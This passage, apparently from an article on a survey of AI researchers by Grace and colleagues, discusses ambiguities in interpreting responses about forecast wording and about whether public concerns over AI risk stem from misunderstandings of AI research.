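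People may have different ideas of what "a lot" means, especially when a date is so uncertain that each would accept a wide range. They may also not know what their colleagues think and assume that most agree with them. Asking respondents for both their own forecast and their guess at other researchers' median forecast would separate these explanations.

When the same respondents were asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues think these answers may reflect a low opinion of how well the public understands AI. But the question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so some respondents may have been thinking of other researchers.
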